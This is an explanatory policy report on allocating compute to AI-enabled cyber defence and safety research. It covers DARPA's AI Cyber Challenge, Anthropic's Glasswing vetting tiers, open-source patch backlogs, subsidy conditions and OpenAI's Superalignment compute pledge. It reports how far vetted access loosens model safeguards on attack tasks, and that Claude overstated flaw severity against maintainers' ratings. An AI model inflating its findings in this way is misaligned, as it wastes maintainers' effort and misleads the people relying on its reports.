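The US defence research agency DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. *SoK* (2026), a study, describes the competition's goal as fully autonomous systems that use language models to find and patch flaws in real C and Java software. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave $350,000 in model credits, according to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025). Cybersecurity Dive reported that forty-two teams competed in the semifinal and seven reached the final, where each had four hours of cloud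 compute to examine 54 million lines of code.

DARPA had planted 70 flaws in the code. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that the finalists found 54 of them (77 per cent) and patched 43 (61 per cent), taking 45 minutes per patch on average. A later DARPA announcement gave the same counts but higher success rates of 86 and 68 per cent, apparently because it divided by the 63 challenges reported in ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. ARPA-H, the US health research agency that ran the contest with DARPA, also reports that teams found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied 11 patches for such flaws.

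The final cost $359,000 in compute and model use, or about $51,000 per team. DARPA's widely quoted figure of $152 is the cost per successful task, which could be a proof that a flaw exists, a patch, or an assessment of a reported flaw. At that price, $359,000 pays for about 2,400 successes. That is far more than the number of flaws, because seven teams were working on the same code and one flaw could produce several successes. The total comes to about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws that at least one team patched. The largest bounties that companies pay for a single flaw are much higher, at hundreds of thousands of dollars.

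Language models accounted for only $82,000 of the spending. The remaining $277,000 went on other computing, so a defender with free model credits but no ordinary cloud budget could not have run these systems. The three companies donated over $1 million in credits, about 13 times what the finalists spent on models in the final, so most of the credits' value was probably in development, when teams had to run unfinished systems many times.

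DARPA then offered the finalists another $1.4 million, up to $10,000 per project, to find and fix flaws in important software outside the contest, and tracked how the teams dealt with its maintainers. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the teams had found 83 flaws by March 2026. If DARPA paid out the whole sum, each flaw cost about $17,000 in prizes, over a hundred times the cost of a successful task in the final. The comparison is loose, since a prize has to cover labour and profit as well as compute, but working with real maintainers clearly takes more than compute.

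### Differential access

Ee, Covino and colleagues (2025) proposed a general policy of this kind in *Asymmetry by Design*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. The policy, which they call differential access, is to control who can use AI with strong cyber abilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. It applies differential technological development to the users of a technology instead of to the technology itself.

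Ee and colleagues describe three approaches for progressively more dangerous capabilities. A developer promotes access to low-risk capabilities as widely as possible, including through open access. For medium-risk capabilities, it controls distribution and gives certain defenders priority. It withholds the most dangerous capabilities by default, but still looks for ways to let some defenders benefit from them. According to IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, a developer first tests what its model can do, then selects the defenders and sets the technical controls.

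The policy works only if defenders can use the access. The IAPS team noted in Lawfare that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a concrete strategy for turning model access into better defences at the organisations that need them most. A rural water company may have no one who can interpret a list of flaws and may depend on a supplier to fix them.

### What vetted defenders receive

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 with about 50 partners, including firms that build and maintain basic internet software. It gave them access to Mythos Preview, a model not on general release, and promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Participants were charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, a token being a short piece of text. At those prices, $100 million buys 800 billion output tokens or 4 trillion input tokens. If the list price covered only chip rental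 at November's rate of $2.95 an hour, the credits would pay for about 3,900 H100s running for a year, or a third of 1 per cent of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025. The real figure is lower if the price includes a profit margin.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, from more than 15 countries and from industries including power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), for most partners a major attack could affect over 100 million people. In August Anthropic offered another $35 million in credits, this time to groups that help secure open-source software, which volunteers often maintain.

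OpenAI committed $10 million in credits through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* invites teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure to apply for the credits. The programme has several levels of access, for users ranging from people securing their own code to organisations that can protect others at scale, and more permissive models require stronger vetting. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber with major names* that the first participants included security researchers, software security groups and large companies. Users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and OpenAI's rules for participants forbid them to share or sell their access.

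Anthropic's vetting is easier to examine because the company publishes its requirements. In October it merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. The terms below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Level | Permitted work | Main evidence | Approved users | Target for a decision |
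|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Identity or business check, description of the work | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, building exploits | Professional credentials or past work, background checks | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids | Proof of authority to test them, review with the US government | 25 | None |

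Individuals can apply only for the Defense level, and need a government photo ID. Organisations must also attest to security measures such as multi-factor authentication, since a stolen account would give an attacker the same access. Applicants must have a paid plan, so approval removes restrictions on the model but does not supply compute.

The access level makes a large difference to what the safeguards block. In a test of 50 attack tasks, they blocked every task at the first prompt for an ordinary user of Claude Opus 5.5, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). They blocked 46 at the Defense level and none at the Red Team level, where the model completed 34, the same number as with no safeguards. At the Red Team level, the public's protection depends almost entirely on Anthropic choosing the right people and monitoring what they do.

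A safer arrangement is to give defenders the model's results without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Mythos in the background and return only a suggested patch or an alert. The customer cannot ask for an attack. This suits a hospital that needs its software repaired, but not a specialist who has to show that a break-in is possible.

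### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month. Several told Anthropic they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of the Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Anthropic model had helped it find in version 148. By October, Anthropic's count of verified flaws from partners for April to July had reached 129,000, The Hacker News reported. That total comes from a survey of some partners, and outsiders can't check it because companies often patch their own software quietly.

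The open-source part of the work is easier to follow. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count, which stood as follows on 2 November.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the model | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Of the reports, 3,225 went straight to maintainers and may contain false alarms, so these stages are not a simple sequence. Maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic says in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it is limited by the human capacity to validate findings. Some maintainers had already asked it in the spring to send reports more slowly.

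VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much harsher. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, counts just 217 fixes and calls the result a staggering failure. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article from a German technology site, explains why this count differs from the figure of 629. The 217 are findings marked "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which a patch has since appeared. The larger number better measures what was repaired, but it is still small.

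Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck misreads this label when it also argues that about 1,650 findings marked as duplicates show that other people found the flaws first. The duplicates show that the model's raw output overstates the number of distinct flaws, but they are not evidence about how quickly outsiders find the same ones.

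Attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding. This could mean that most of the flaws were of little use to attackers, or that defenders patched the dangerous ones in time.

Maintainers' complaints about quality are better founded. KIberblick reports that the developers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, spent hours on five "confirmed" Mythos findings and ended up with one low-severity flaw. Of 34 later reports to curl that are now public, the project rejected 19, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine, according to VulnCheck. In one analysis that KIberblick cites, Claude rated 91.5 per cent of flaws as high or critical, but maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 per cent.

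More compute for scanning would add to this backlog. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* sends unreviewed reports to projects that volunteer for them, and is meant for projects that can already keep up with serious reports. Anthropic's reviewers therefore no longer limit how many reports are sent, but the maintainers have to review them instead.

Patching goes much faster where a company has paid staff and owns the code. Customers of Anthropic's scanning product used a publicly available model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. At that time, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. Checking flaws carefully before reporting them also helps. KIberblick's own small scanning project reported 120 flaws with evidence for each, and maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of them.

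Some compute can go into writing the patches. The AI Cyber Challenge showed that this is possible, and many Glasswing partners do it. However, AI-written patches can introduce new flaws, so somebody still has to review them, and Anthropic's product requires a human to approve each one. By August the company had donated $4 million to open-source security organisations, compared with the $100 million it had promised in credits. Moving some of the money from credits to maintainers' pay would probably produce more repairs to open-source software.

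In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objects that Anthropic withholds the details needed to judge its claims, and he denies that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models. If he is right about the other models, attackers can already use some of them, and the defenders' head start is shorter than Anthropic believes.

### Who is left out, and for how long

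In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that most assessments expect China to have such models in slightly under a year, if it does not have them already. UK AISI found that leading open models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, which suggests a similar or shorter lead for closed models.

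Patching, however, is slow. Maintainers patched 629 reported open-source flaws in the seven months after Glasswing's launch, or about 90 a month. At that rate, the other 4,458 reports would take around four years. The true backlog is smaller because some reports are wrong or too minor to fix. Maintainers will also deal with the worst flaws first. But a lead of several months mainly helps organisations that can patch within that time. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch, and users then had to install the update.

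The first defenders to get access were mostly large organisations. This is partly defensible, since a repair to a widely used program protects everyone who runs it. Such repairs do less for a local government with its own neglected systems, the kind of defender that *The dual use gap* predicts will miss out. Scanning tools that return only patches could reach such defenders, provided somebody pays for both the scan and the repair.

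Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that Britain's AISI received Mythos and that Anthropic offered it to the EU, but that most of the world had no access. Access can also be withdrawn. R Street notes that Anthropic paused its rollout after an American federal decision barred foreign nationals from using its models. A foreign power company that relies on an American model for its defence therefore has to plan for losing access.

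In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt consider the company programmes important but limited in scope, and want the US government to lead a larger effort. A government could include defenders whom companies would not profit from serving. It would also gain more say over which countries wait for access, which would make the problem Chatham House describes harder to solve.

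### The COVID-19 computing consortium

On 22 March 2020 the White House announced the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, a voluntary pool of supercomputer time organised with IBM and the Department of Energy. Membership grew to 43 organisations, including national laboratories, universities, NASA, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and partners abroad. Members kept control of their machines, which had a combined peak speed of about 600 petaflops, or 600 million billion calculations a second.

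Researchers sent a short proposal through a single website. A panel of experts judged how much the project was likely to help against the disease, whether it needed a supercomputer, and whether the team knew how to use one. The consortium then matched each accepted project with a machine that suited its software, and the machine's owner gave the team access. Applicants didn't have to know which of dozens of systems to ask for, and decisions took days instead of the months that INCITE takes.

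The consortium received more than 175 proposals and supported around 100 projects. Teams simulated the virus's proteins, searched existing drugs for ones that might bind to them, and modelled how droplets spread through air. Compute limited this work because simulating the motion of millions of atoms takes a supercomputer. Rommie Amaro's group at the University of California, San Diego, simulated the spike protein the virus uses to enter cells, and shared a special Gordon Bell Prize, a leading supercomputing award.

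Clinical trials and manufacturing, not compute, set the pace of the first COVID-19 vaccines. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health finalised their vaccine's sequence on 13 January 2020, within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, six days before the White House announced the consortium, and American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December. Trials and manufacturing took up most of those nine months, and a faster computer could not have shown any sooner whether vaccinated people were falling ill less often.

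The main later assessment of how to organise such a pool is a blueprint for a National Strategic Computing Reserve, published by the US National Science and Technology Council in October 2021. The reserve would keep emergency arrangements in place between emergencies, and would include software, data and technical experts as well as machines. Including experts is sensible, because in 2020 the consortium depended on staff who set aside their normal work to review proposals and help new users.

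### Compute for vaccines, detection and screening

When the Omicron variant of the coronavirus escaped an existing antibody treatment, a team at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California used supercomputers to look for changes to the antibody that would restore its effect. The team narrowed more than 10^17 possible designs to 376 for laboratory tests, and some of those worked against Omicron. Compute was essential because no laboratory could have made and tested every design, but the final choice still depended on experiments.

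In August 2024, the US Department of Defense and the National Nuclear Security Administration announced a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory dedicated to biodefence, including studying new threats and designing treatments. They also announced a nearby laboratory that uses robots to test the designs. This eases the next limit, testing capacity, because a team that can test only ten proteins a week gains little from a computer that generates thousands. Vaccine researchers without a dedicated supercomputer can apply to general programmes, such as Britain's open access call.

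Biodefence has a dual-use problem similar to the one in cybersecurity. Software that designs a protein to block a virus could also help someone design a toxin. A funder can reduce the risk by vetting applicants, as Anthropic does, and by supporting work that is less useful to attackers, such as detecting outbreaks.

Detection and screening need less compute than design. To spot a new pathogen in wastewater, a public health agency must collect samples, sequence the genetic material and compare the results with known organisms. The comparison can use a lot of computing if the agency sequences everything in every sample, but it cannot reveal an outbreak in a city where nobody takes samples. Companies that make DNA to order can check each order against lists of dangerous sequences with little computing. Microsoft researchers showed in 2025 that AI-redesigned toxins could evade such checks, and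 screening companies responded by updating their software. A buyer could still go to a supplier that doesn't screen its orders, and giving compute to the suppliers that do would not prevent that.

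## Conditions attached to subsidised compute

Merit review chooses projects before they start. A government can also influence what recipients do afterwards by offering cheap machine time, land, electricity or fast permits in exchange for accepting certain duties. Governments can often do this without a new law because the recipient agrees to the terms, though the recipient can also turn the offer down.

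Users of public machines and builders of data centres accept very different duties. A researcher on a public supercomputer accepts conditions on one project, usually for a few months, and the operator can cut off access quickly. A company that builds a subsidised data centre accepts conditions on a site that will run for years, and sometimes on its customers' work there. Conditions on builders could affect frontier models, but conditions on users rarely do, because frontier developers train those models on chips they own or rent privately.

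### What the clauses require

Three documents provide examples of these conditions. The University of Bristol's *Access Terms* is the contract for everyone who uses Isambard-AI. *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025) is Executive Order 14141, which President Biden signed on 14 January 2025 to bring data centres to federal land. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) invites companies to build "AI gigafactories", very large data centres from which the EU and European governments will buy compute time.

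| Requirement | Users of Isambard-AI | Builders of data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted purpose | Only the approved project, with no commercial use | EU: public approval for any significant change in the site's purpose |
| Safety evaluation | No specific duty in the main terms | US order: an agreement to let a government institute evaluate models (revoked) |
| Security | Protected accounts, approved data locations, export-control rules | US order: standards for protecting the site and model weights (revoked). EU: extra measures for sensitive work |
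| Publication | Useful results made public | None among the US order's lease terms |
| Share of capacity | Does not apply | EU: a guaranteed share for public buyers |

A duty to have models tested would matter most for frontier AI, and the only example in the table is no longer in force. Isambard-AI's users must obey any AI law that applies to them, but its main terms do not require them to test their models for dangerous capabilities.

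Reserving a share of capacity for safety researchers is so far only a proposal. European governments will decide for themselves how to use the compute they buy, according to earlier guidance from EuroHPC JU, so safety researchers will have to persuade each country separately.

Some conditions can also conflict. If a team finds a cheap way to remove a model's safeguards, the result is useful and Isambard-AI's terms call for publishing it, but the details could help people misuse the model. For that kind of project, a funder should probably allow a delay or let the team withhold details.

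### Executive Order 14141

The order required the Defense and Energy Departments each to look for at least three sites where private companies could build frontier data centres. The departments were to choose developers by 30 June 2025, and the sites were to run at full capacity by the end of 2027.

The government offered developers sites, help connecting them to the grid, and priority for federal permits, but no money. It aimed to issue all construction permits by the end of 2025. In return, developers would pay market rent for the land and cover the cost of new power lines and the agencies' environmental reviews.

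The leases were to include several duties related to safety and access:

- **Evaluation.** The owner or operator would sign a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, to help it evaluate models for national-security and other significant risks.
- **Security.** Developers would follow government standards for protecting the site, its equipment and the weights of models stored there.
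- **Government use.** Developers would offer the government their models for national-security work, on terms at least as good as the market's, and join in regular assessments of what those models meant for national security.
- **Spare compute.** Operators would plan to offer chips not dedicated to frontier training to start-ups and small firms, without favouring particular customers.

The evaluation clause covered any model that a developer trained, ran or stored at the site. A company could not avoid the clause by training a model elsewhere and then moving it in, but it could by keeping the model off the site. The order set no standard for models to pass and gave the institute no power to delay a release. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements with the institute, so the clause would have changed the most for developers without one.

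The spare-compute clause was weaker still. It set no minimum, so an operator that used every chip for frontier training would have had nothing to share. It also covered commercial use by small companies, which would have left out a university safety group. The two departments could drop any of these terms they thought did not serve national defence or the public interest.

President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, after 190 days, through *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). The administration objected that the old order would have burdened data centres with "pages of DEI and climate requirements" (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, 2025). No developer appears to have signed a lease under the old order, so its evaluation clause was never tested.

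The new order provides more support than the earlier one and attaches fewer conditions. Federal land is still available, and the Commerce Department may also provide loans, grants, tax incentives or advance purchases for projects that qualify, for instance by needing more than 100 megawatts of new power. The order does not require recipients to let anyone evaluate their models. A department could still add that requirement to an individual lease, but the order does not direct it to.

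### Terms on public machines

Britain's programme is growing. *AI Research Resource* (2026), the government's page on it, listed Isambard-AI and Dawn, a machine at Cambridge, as available to researchers and companies in August 2026. Projects using Dawn must take place in the UK and aim for benefits there, according to the University of Cambridge's *Access to Dawn*.

Isambard-AI's terms ban commercial use, yet start-ups such as Cosine use it. The terms let the university agree in writing to projects outside the usual research grants, so these companies may have separate arrangements. Or the university may treat a company's research as non-commercial until the company sells something. An equally vague safety condition would be just as easy to get around.

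The purposes a subsidy permits can also favour capability research. One British call, which Startup Networks reposted, offered up to 150,000 GPU-hours for projects that "will expand AI capabilities and push current AI boundaries". A team could have used that time to make a model more dangerous and still met the call's conditions.

The EU's planned gigafactories will be much larger than JUPITER, which has about 24,000 H100e. EuroHPC plans to support four medium sites, which must eventually reach at least 75,000 H100e, and three large ones, which must reach 100,000. Each site will cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion. The EU will pay at most €500 million towards a medium site and €1 billion towards a large one, and never more than 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment. Participating countries must at least match the EU's contribution.

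Most of the conditions protect European control. A European-controlled entity must lead each project, and a public governance body must approve major ownership changes. The builder must screen everyone who uses the site, including the customers of any American cloud company that rents part of it. EuroHPC wrote these rules for security and sovereignty, but a government could use the same screening to ask large users whether outsiders had evaluated their models.

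The public share could also matter for safety research. If public buyers took a fifth of a 100,000-H100e site and reserved a tenth of that for safety, they would set aside 2,000 H100e, about as much as NVIDIA's pledge would supply at November's price. Both fractions are assumptions, and the real share will depend on the prices bidders offer.

The IndiaAI Mission, which India's cabinet approved in March 2024 for five years, pays up to 40 per cent of an eligible user's bill at approved private cloud companies. In April 2025 it chose the start-up Sarvam AI to build an Indian large language model, with 4,096 H100s for six months. That is about 18 million GPU-hours, more than twice the total offered in Britain's 2026 open access call. The mission has a separate budget for research on safe and trusted AI. Like Britain and the EU, India has mainly used subsidised compute to build up its own AI industry.

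### CalCompute

CalCompute, California's planned public computing cluster, does not exist yet. SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI safety, called for a consortium to design the cluster, preferably within the University of California. According to the text reproduced by CounselStack, the cluster should advance AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". The law leaves the consortium to recommend who may use it and on what terms.

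The CalCompute section takes effect only if the state sets aside money for it, and the state left the project out of its budget in May 2026. An independent group then formed its own consortium with the approval of the state's Government Operations Agency, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026). The consortium includes researchers from seven California universities. A pitch on Manifund, a charitable funding website, sought donations to write the report that the law describes.

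State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code* sets a deadline of 1 January 2027 for the report. But without the money, the legal duty to produce it has probably never taken effect. The law also describes a consortium of 14 appointed members, including three from labour organisations whom the Speaker of the Assembly would choose. A self-appointed group has less standing with the legislature, which would still have to fund a cluster.

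On 16 November the Government Operations Agency gave CalCompute a clearer safety role by recommending a publicly owned machine on which independent researchers could test advanced AI systems, evaluate safety measures and look for security risks. The consortium's director, Daniel Romo, supports this but told StateScoop that safety oversight is "such a small aspect" of what communities need. If the state builds CalCompute, safety researchers may need a reserved share of its compute, and they would still depend on developers for access to closed models.

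### Enforcement

Public operators usually make reporting their first condition. Isambard-AI's users must provide information about their data and software when the university reasonably asks for it to check compliance. Under UKRI's *Schedule 1*, the funder can publish award details and share information to report outcomes. EuroHPC JU has a final report form even for its smallest awards, which it decides within two working days. These reports help a funder discover that a project departed from its plan, but most arrive after the team has used the compute.

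The University of Bristol can stop a running job, suspend a team that seems to be breaking the terms, and close its accounts after a serious breach. It can also sue to recover its losses, including damage to its reputation, but the main terms have no separate provision for making a team repay the value of the compute.

Operators do use these powers. In 2014 the inspector general of the US National Science Foundation reported that a researcher had mined bitcoin on supercomputers funded by the foundation. The computing was worth about $150,000 and produced $8,000 to $10,000 of bitcoin. The two universities involved ended the researcher's access, and the foundation suspended the researcher from federal funding. Bitcoin mining is easy to recognise, but an operator would have more trouble proving that an approved interpretability project had turned into capability research.

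The closest precedent for builders comes from manufacturing. In 2020 Wisconsin refused tax credits to the electronics company Foxconn because it had not built the factory it promised or hired enough workers, and the two sides later agreed on a much smaller deal. Wisconsin could easily refuse the credits because it had tied them to results it could count and had not yet paid them out.

EuroHPC has some of the same advantage because it will pay for gigafactory time in instalments. Four-fifths of the EU's maximum contribution is for a second phase, which depends on the next EU budget. The EU could also make that money conditional on a builder's conduct in the first phase. EuroHPC said before the tender that a builder who failed to complete the agreed project would probably face penalties or lose the contract.

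Executive Order 14141 gave the government little leverage over developers that obstructed evaluations. It called for penalties in the regulations on hardware security, but named none for obstruction. The government would have granted its main benefits, the permits and the grid connection, before the first model ran. Afterwards it could have threatened to end the lease, but few officials would have closed a data centre worth billions of dollars over a late evaluation.

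### When a developer can refuse

A company will accept a condition only if the subsidy is worth more to it than the cost of complying. Suppose a government offers *q* chips at a discount *d* from the market price, and in return the company must move a share *f* of its whole fleet, *F*, to safety research that it would not otherwise do. If we measure both sides in chips, the company gains only if

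*d* × *q* > *f* × *F*.

The largest share it would accept is therefore *dq*/*F*. A 50% discount on 10,000 H100e is worth about $129 million a year at November's price and gives the following limits.

| Company | Whole fleet, including the subsidised chips | Largest share it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 20,000 H100e | 25 per cent |
| Medium-sized developer | 200,000 H100e | 2.5 per cent |
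| Anthropic, end of 2025 | 1.19 million H100e | 0.42 per cent |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.74 million H100e | 0.29 per cent |

A safety research condition on subsidised compute most influences the companies with the least compute. A frontier developer would refuse to commit more than a fraction of a per cent of its compute unless it already wanted to do the research, as some developers do when they voluntarily reserve a share for safety.

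The limit is 5,000 H100e in every row. The government could spend the same $129 million on renting 5,000 H100e directly for safety researchers, whom it would choose itself. A conditional subsidy is better only when the duty places a small burden on the developer but is valuable to everyone else. Access for evaluators is a good example because it takes some staff time and a modest amount of compute, and the government cannot buy it from another supplier. The burden rises sharply if an evaluation might delay a release, so developers would resist that condition much harder.

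Land, power and permits may give a government more leverage, because even a developer with plenty of money can wait years for a grid connection. A site with 100 megawatts of computing equipment, using chips like the GB200, would hold about 121,000 H100e, which would rent for about $3.1 billion a year at November's price. If federal help opens the site six months early, the developer gains computing worth about $1.6 billion. If a fifth of that remains after paying for chips, electricity and other costs, the head start is worth about $310 million, which would cover giving 5 per cent of the site to public-interest users for two years.

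That leverage has limits too, because the developer can look for private land, generate its own electricity or build in another country. The head start is worth only as much as the time it saves over the best alternative. Other conditions also reduce the lease's value to the developer. Order 14141 required new clean power that matched the site's consumption hour by hour, and American-made chips or a plan to qualify them. Either requirement could have cost a developer far more than an evaluation agreement. A government that mainly wants safety should put fewer other demands in the lease.

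A government could also make safety conditions compulsory instead of attaching them to subsidies that developers can refuse. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends that the state require AI companies to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, whether or not they receive public help. The Government Operations Agency would pay for CalCompute through a surcharge on the fees that developers pay the organisations that verify their systems. Even a developer with a million chips could not avoid these requirements by refusing a subsidy. But the plan works only if the legislature makes verification compulsory, because a surcharge on optional verification would give developers another reason to avoid it.

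## Safety shares inside frontier laboratories

A developer can also set its own safety share without a subsidy or a law. The best-known pledge of this kind is OpenAI's, made in July 2023, to devote a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to controlling future AI systems. Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team it had set up for the work, and people familiar with the team said it had never received anything close to that amount. OpenAI replied that it was keeping its promise, and the pledge was worded loosely enough that both accounts could be true.

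### The wording of OpenAI's pledge

OpenAI made the pledge in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), a post about a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. OpenAI wanted to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The plan depended on compute because the team would build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then run it at very large scale. The team would test its methods by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether it could detect the misalignment.

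OpenAI states the pledge twice in the post. In the opening summary, it says it is starting a team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Later, it dedicates the 20 per cent "over the next four years" to the problem of aligning superintelligence, and says it expects many teams to contribute. Anyone who read only the summary would think the compute was for the new team. Under the later wording, OpenAI could also count other teams' work, provided it concerns superintelligence. Safety work on current models such as ChatGPT apparently would not count, because OpenAI describes it as existing work that the new team would add to.

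Both versions refer to compute "secured to date", which means a fixed stock as of July 2023. What counts as secured is a little unclear, since a company can secure chips by contract long before they run. Many readers missed the restriction. The South China Morning Post reported that the project would take a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, and it mentioned the four years next to the word "secured", which made the pledge seem to cover compute that OpenAI had yet to buy.

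### Refused requests

In May 2024, days after Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI, Kahn (2024) reported in *Fortune* that the company had never given their team the 20 per cent of its computing power it had promised. About six people familiar with the team's work told him that the team received a much smaller amount through the ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassesses every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests, even though its total never came near 20 per cent.

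One source told Kahn that OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent in each, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. The team, which had about 25 members by the end, therefore couldn't tell how much compute it was owed in any quarter.

The sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. The sources also thought Sutskever had been the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for chips. If so, the team's compute depended on one executive's standing rather than on the public pledge.

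Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI did not respond to his questions. Two people made similar complaints under their own names. Leike wrote when he left that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee, told a US Senate hearing that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. Neither gave a percentage, so the evidence that the team was short of compute is much stronger than the evidence for any particular figure.

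Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike by describing an approach that emphasized testing models under development over theoretical work on future ones. OpenAI may have believed that this testing was a better use of its safety compute, which would be a reason to change the plan. But the original post had described such work as separate from the pledge.

### OpenAI's answer to the Senate

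In a letter of 22 July 2024, five senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its commitment to dedicate 20 per cent of "its computing resources" to AI safety research (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). They also asked what steps it was taking if so, and what percentage it was dedicating if not. The senators left out that the commitment covered only compute "secured to date", so they described a far larger commitment than OpenAI had made.

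Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would continue to uphold its promise, NDTV reported. The senators had asked for the actual percentage only if the answer was no, so OpenAI did not have to give one. Kwon's letter said the 20 per cent applied to computing resources OpenAI "had secured", but it described the other terms more loosely than the original post had.

| | What the compute is for | Fraction of what | Period |
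|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the post, July 2023 | "This effort", introduced along with the new team | Compute secured to date | None stated for the compute |
| Main text of the post, July 2023 | Aligning superintelligence, by many teams | Compute secured to date | The next four years |
| Letter to senators, July 2024 | AI safety across the company | Compute OpenAI had secured | Several years |

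The change in the first column matters most. OpenAI told the senators that it had always meant the commitment to cover safety efforts across the company. The main text of the original post partly supports this, because OpenAI wrote there that it expected many teams to contribute. But it does not support extending the pledge from superintelligence alignment to AI safety in general, which could include filtering ChatGPT's answers or testing a product before release. Under that wider definition, OpenAI could have met its target with work it had planned before the pledge.

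The four-year period in the original post ends in July 2027, so OpenAI could have given the work very little compute so far and still meet the literal pledge by providing the rest in the last few months.

### A fifth of a fixed stock

A pledge to devote a fixed amount of compute to safety research would be easy to keep, because that amount quickly becomes a smaller share of a growing fleet. If a developer has 100 units of compute when it makes the pledge, keeps 20 of them on safety research, and quadruples its total every year, the safety share falls from 20% to 5% after one year and 1.25% after two.

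| Years after the pledge | Total compute | Share that 20 units represent | Units needed to stay at 20 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 per cent | 20 |
| 1 | 400 | 5 per cent | 80 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 1.25 per cent | 320 |
| 3 | 6,400 | 0.31 per cent | 1,280 |
| 4 | 25,600 | 0.08 per cent | 5,120 |

The share after *t* years is 20 per cent ÷ 4^*t*. If the total grows smoothly, the developer uses

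100 × (4^4 − 1) ÷ ln 4 ≈ 18,400 unit-years

of compute over the four years, where a unit-year is one unit running for a year. Twenty units running throughout supply 80 unit-years, or 0.43 per cent of that. If the pledge means 5 units a year, safety research gets 20 unit-years, or 0.11 per cent. A fifth of the developer's compute at each moment, which is what many people thought OpenAI had promised, would come to about 3,680 unit-years. That is 46 times as much as the more generous of the two literal readings.

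Fourfold growth is a reasonable assumption for OpenAI, whose fleet grew about 4.5-fold in 2025. Even at threefold annual growth, which is You's estimate for OpenAI's compute spending, the 20 units would fall to 0.25 per cent of the total after four years.

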